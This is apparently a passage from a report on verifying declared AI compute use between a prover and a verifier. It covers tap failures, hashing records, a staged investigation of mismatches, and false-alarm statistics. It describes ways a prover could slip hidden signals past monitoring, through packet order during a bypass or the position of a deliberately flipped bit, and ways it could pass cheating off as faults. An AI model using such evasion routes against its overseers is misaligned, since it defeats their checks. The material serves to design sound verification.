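| Failure | Cost to the prover | Cost to the verifier | Who might cause it on purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passive tap's receiver fails | None if service continues | No record until repair | Prover |
| An active tap fails and traffic stops | Lost service | Little, since nothing gets out | Verifier |
| An active tap fails and a bypass opens | None if service continues | Hidden signals can get out | Prover |

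During a bypass, one 100-gigabit link could in theory carry up to a terabyte of data hidden in packet order in about two hours. Real traffic would carry much less, but the parties would probably still want to limit a bypass to minutes. A passive tap outside the bypass could keep hashing the packets' contents during that time, so the verifier would still have a record of them, although it couldn't control the hidden signals.

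A strict policy would shut down the chips themselves. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes a regime in which the operator powers off hardware that monitoring can't verify, and the verifier keeps checking that it stays off. As a last resort, the whole site shuts down. This protects the verifier well, but a verifier that controlled the monitoring equipment could fake a fault to shut down a rival's data centre.

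Spare equipment makes these choices less frequent. Suppose a receiver is down 0.1% of the time, or about nine hours a year. If two receivers fail independently, both are down for about 30 seconds a year. But if they share a power supply that is down 0.01% of the time, the record has gaps totalling almost an hour a year. Separate power supplies would help more than a third receiver.

Spare wardens reduce the prover's outages in the same way if their connection tables are up to date. Neither kind of spare helps much against sabotage by someone who can reach both the original device and its spare, so the parties also need to guard the spares.

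### What a mismatch can mean

Cankaya counts it as an outright failure if the prover in an audit can't produce data that matches a hash. If the data matches but replay gives a different answer, he says the cause might be a false declaration, undeclared work or a technical fault, and the parties need to investigate.

The stricter rule is fair only if the prover can challenge a wrong hash when it arrives. Otherwise, a faulty tap could make an honest prover fail months later. The prover checks every hash, so it will encounter even rare errors. At two million hashes a second, an error rate of one in a trillion would produce a wrong hash about every six days.

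Some faults have recognisable patterns. If the tap misses a packet, every hash will be wrong until the next agreed starting point. A software fault may affect many answers after an update. A single flipped bit in the tap's memory affects one hash, and the prover can test for it by flipping each bit of its own data in turn.

A block of 100 packets of 250 bytes has 200,000 bits, so the test takes 200,000 hashes. Hardware that can hash a 400-gigabit link could compute them all in about a tenth of a second. A match would show that the two versions differ by exactly one bit, but not who changed it. A prover that changed it on purpose could convey almost 18 bits of information through the bit's position, so the parties would need to count these errors towards the number of faults they tolerate.

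Cankaya wants the parties to agree on an investigation that starts with little disclosure and ends by identifying either an error or malice. He doesn't specify the steps, but they could run as follows:

1. The parties compare the hashes from spare processors and test for flipped bits and missing packets. The verifier sees no plaintext.
2. They examine the equipment's error counts, power records and software versions.
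3. The closed facility replays the work on other machines, with fuller records of how the prover's chips ran it. It also checks other work from the same chips and period.
4. Both parties remove the suspect equipment and send it to a laboratory.
5. If the cause is still unclear, agreed experts examine the disputed data inside the facility and release only their finding.

Missing evidence could stop the process at any stage, so the parties would need deadlines and a rule for what happens if one refuses to cooperate. The result might also be unclear, because a capable attacker would try to make tampering look like a fault. Cankaya cites the mistaken intelligence about Iraq's weapons as a warning against acting on ambiguous technical evidence.

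### How false alarms add up

As an illustration, suppose the verifier replays 3,200 random records a month, and one honest record in 10,000 fails replay because of a technical fault. A cheating prover misreports one record in 1,000, and replay detects every false record it checks. Before the audit, the verifier thinks there is a 1% chance that the prover is cheating that month.

An honest prover would then have at least one mismatch in 27% of months, and a cheating prover in 97%. Since cheating is rare in this example, most alarms would still be false:

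(0.01 × 0.97) / (0.01 × 0.97 + 0.99 × 0.27) ≈ 3.5%.

The table compares this with two stricter rules. The retest in the last row clears 99% of false alarms and no real violations.

| Rule for opening a full investigation | Honest prover investigated in a month | Cheating prover investigated | Chance that an investigation concerns real cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any mismatch | 27% | 97% | 3.5% |
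| Three or more mismatches | 0.4% | 68% | 62% |
| Any mismatch that survives a retest | 0.3% | 96% | 75% |

Waiting for three mismatches prevents most false alarms but misses almost a third of cheating provers in a given month. A good retest works better because it removes false alarms without ignoring isolated violations.

The retest has to work even if the prover tries to cheat. If the prover could pass off half of its false records as faults, the chance of catching it would fall from 96% to 80%.

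Before relying on any such rule, the parties would need to measure how often technical faults occur. Cankaya calls for tests to find the typical false alarms and their causes. If one honest record in 10,000 fails, a trial with 100,000 replays would produce only about ten failures, so a short demonstration wouldn't be enough to set the threshold.
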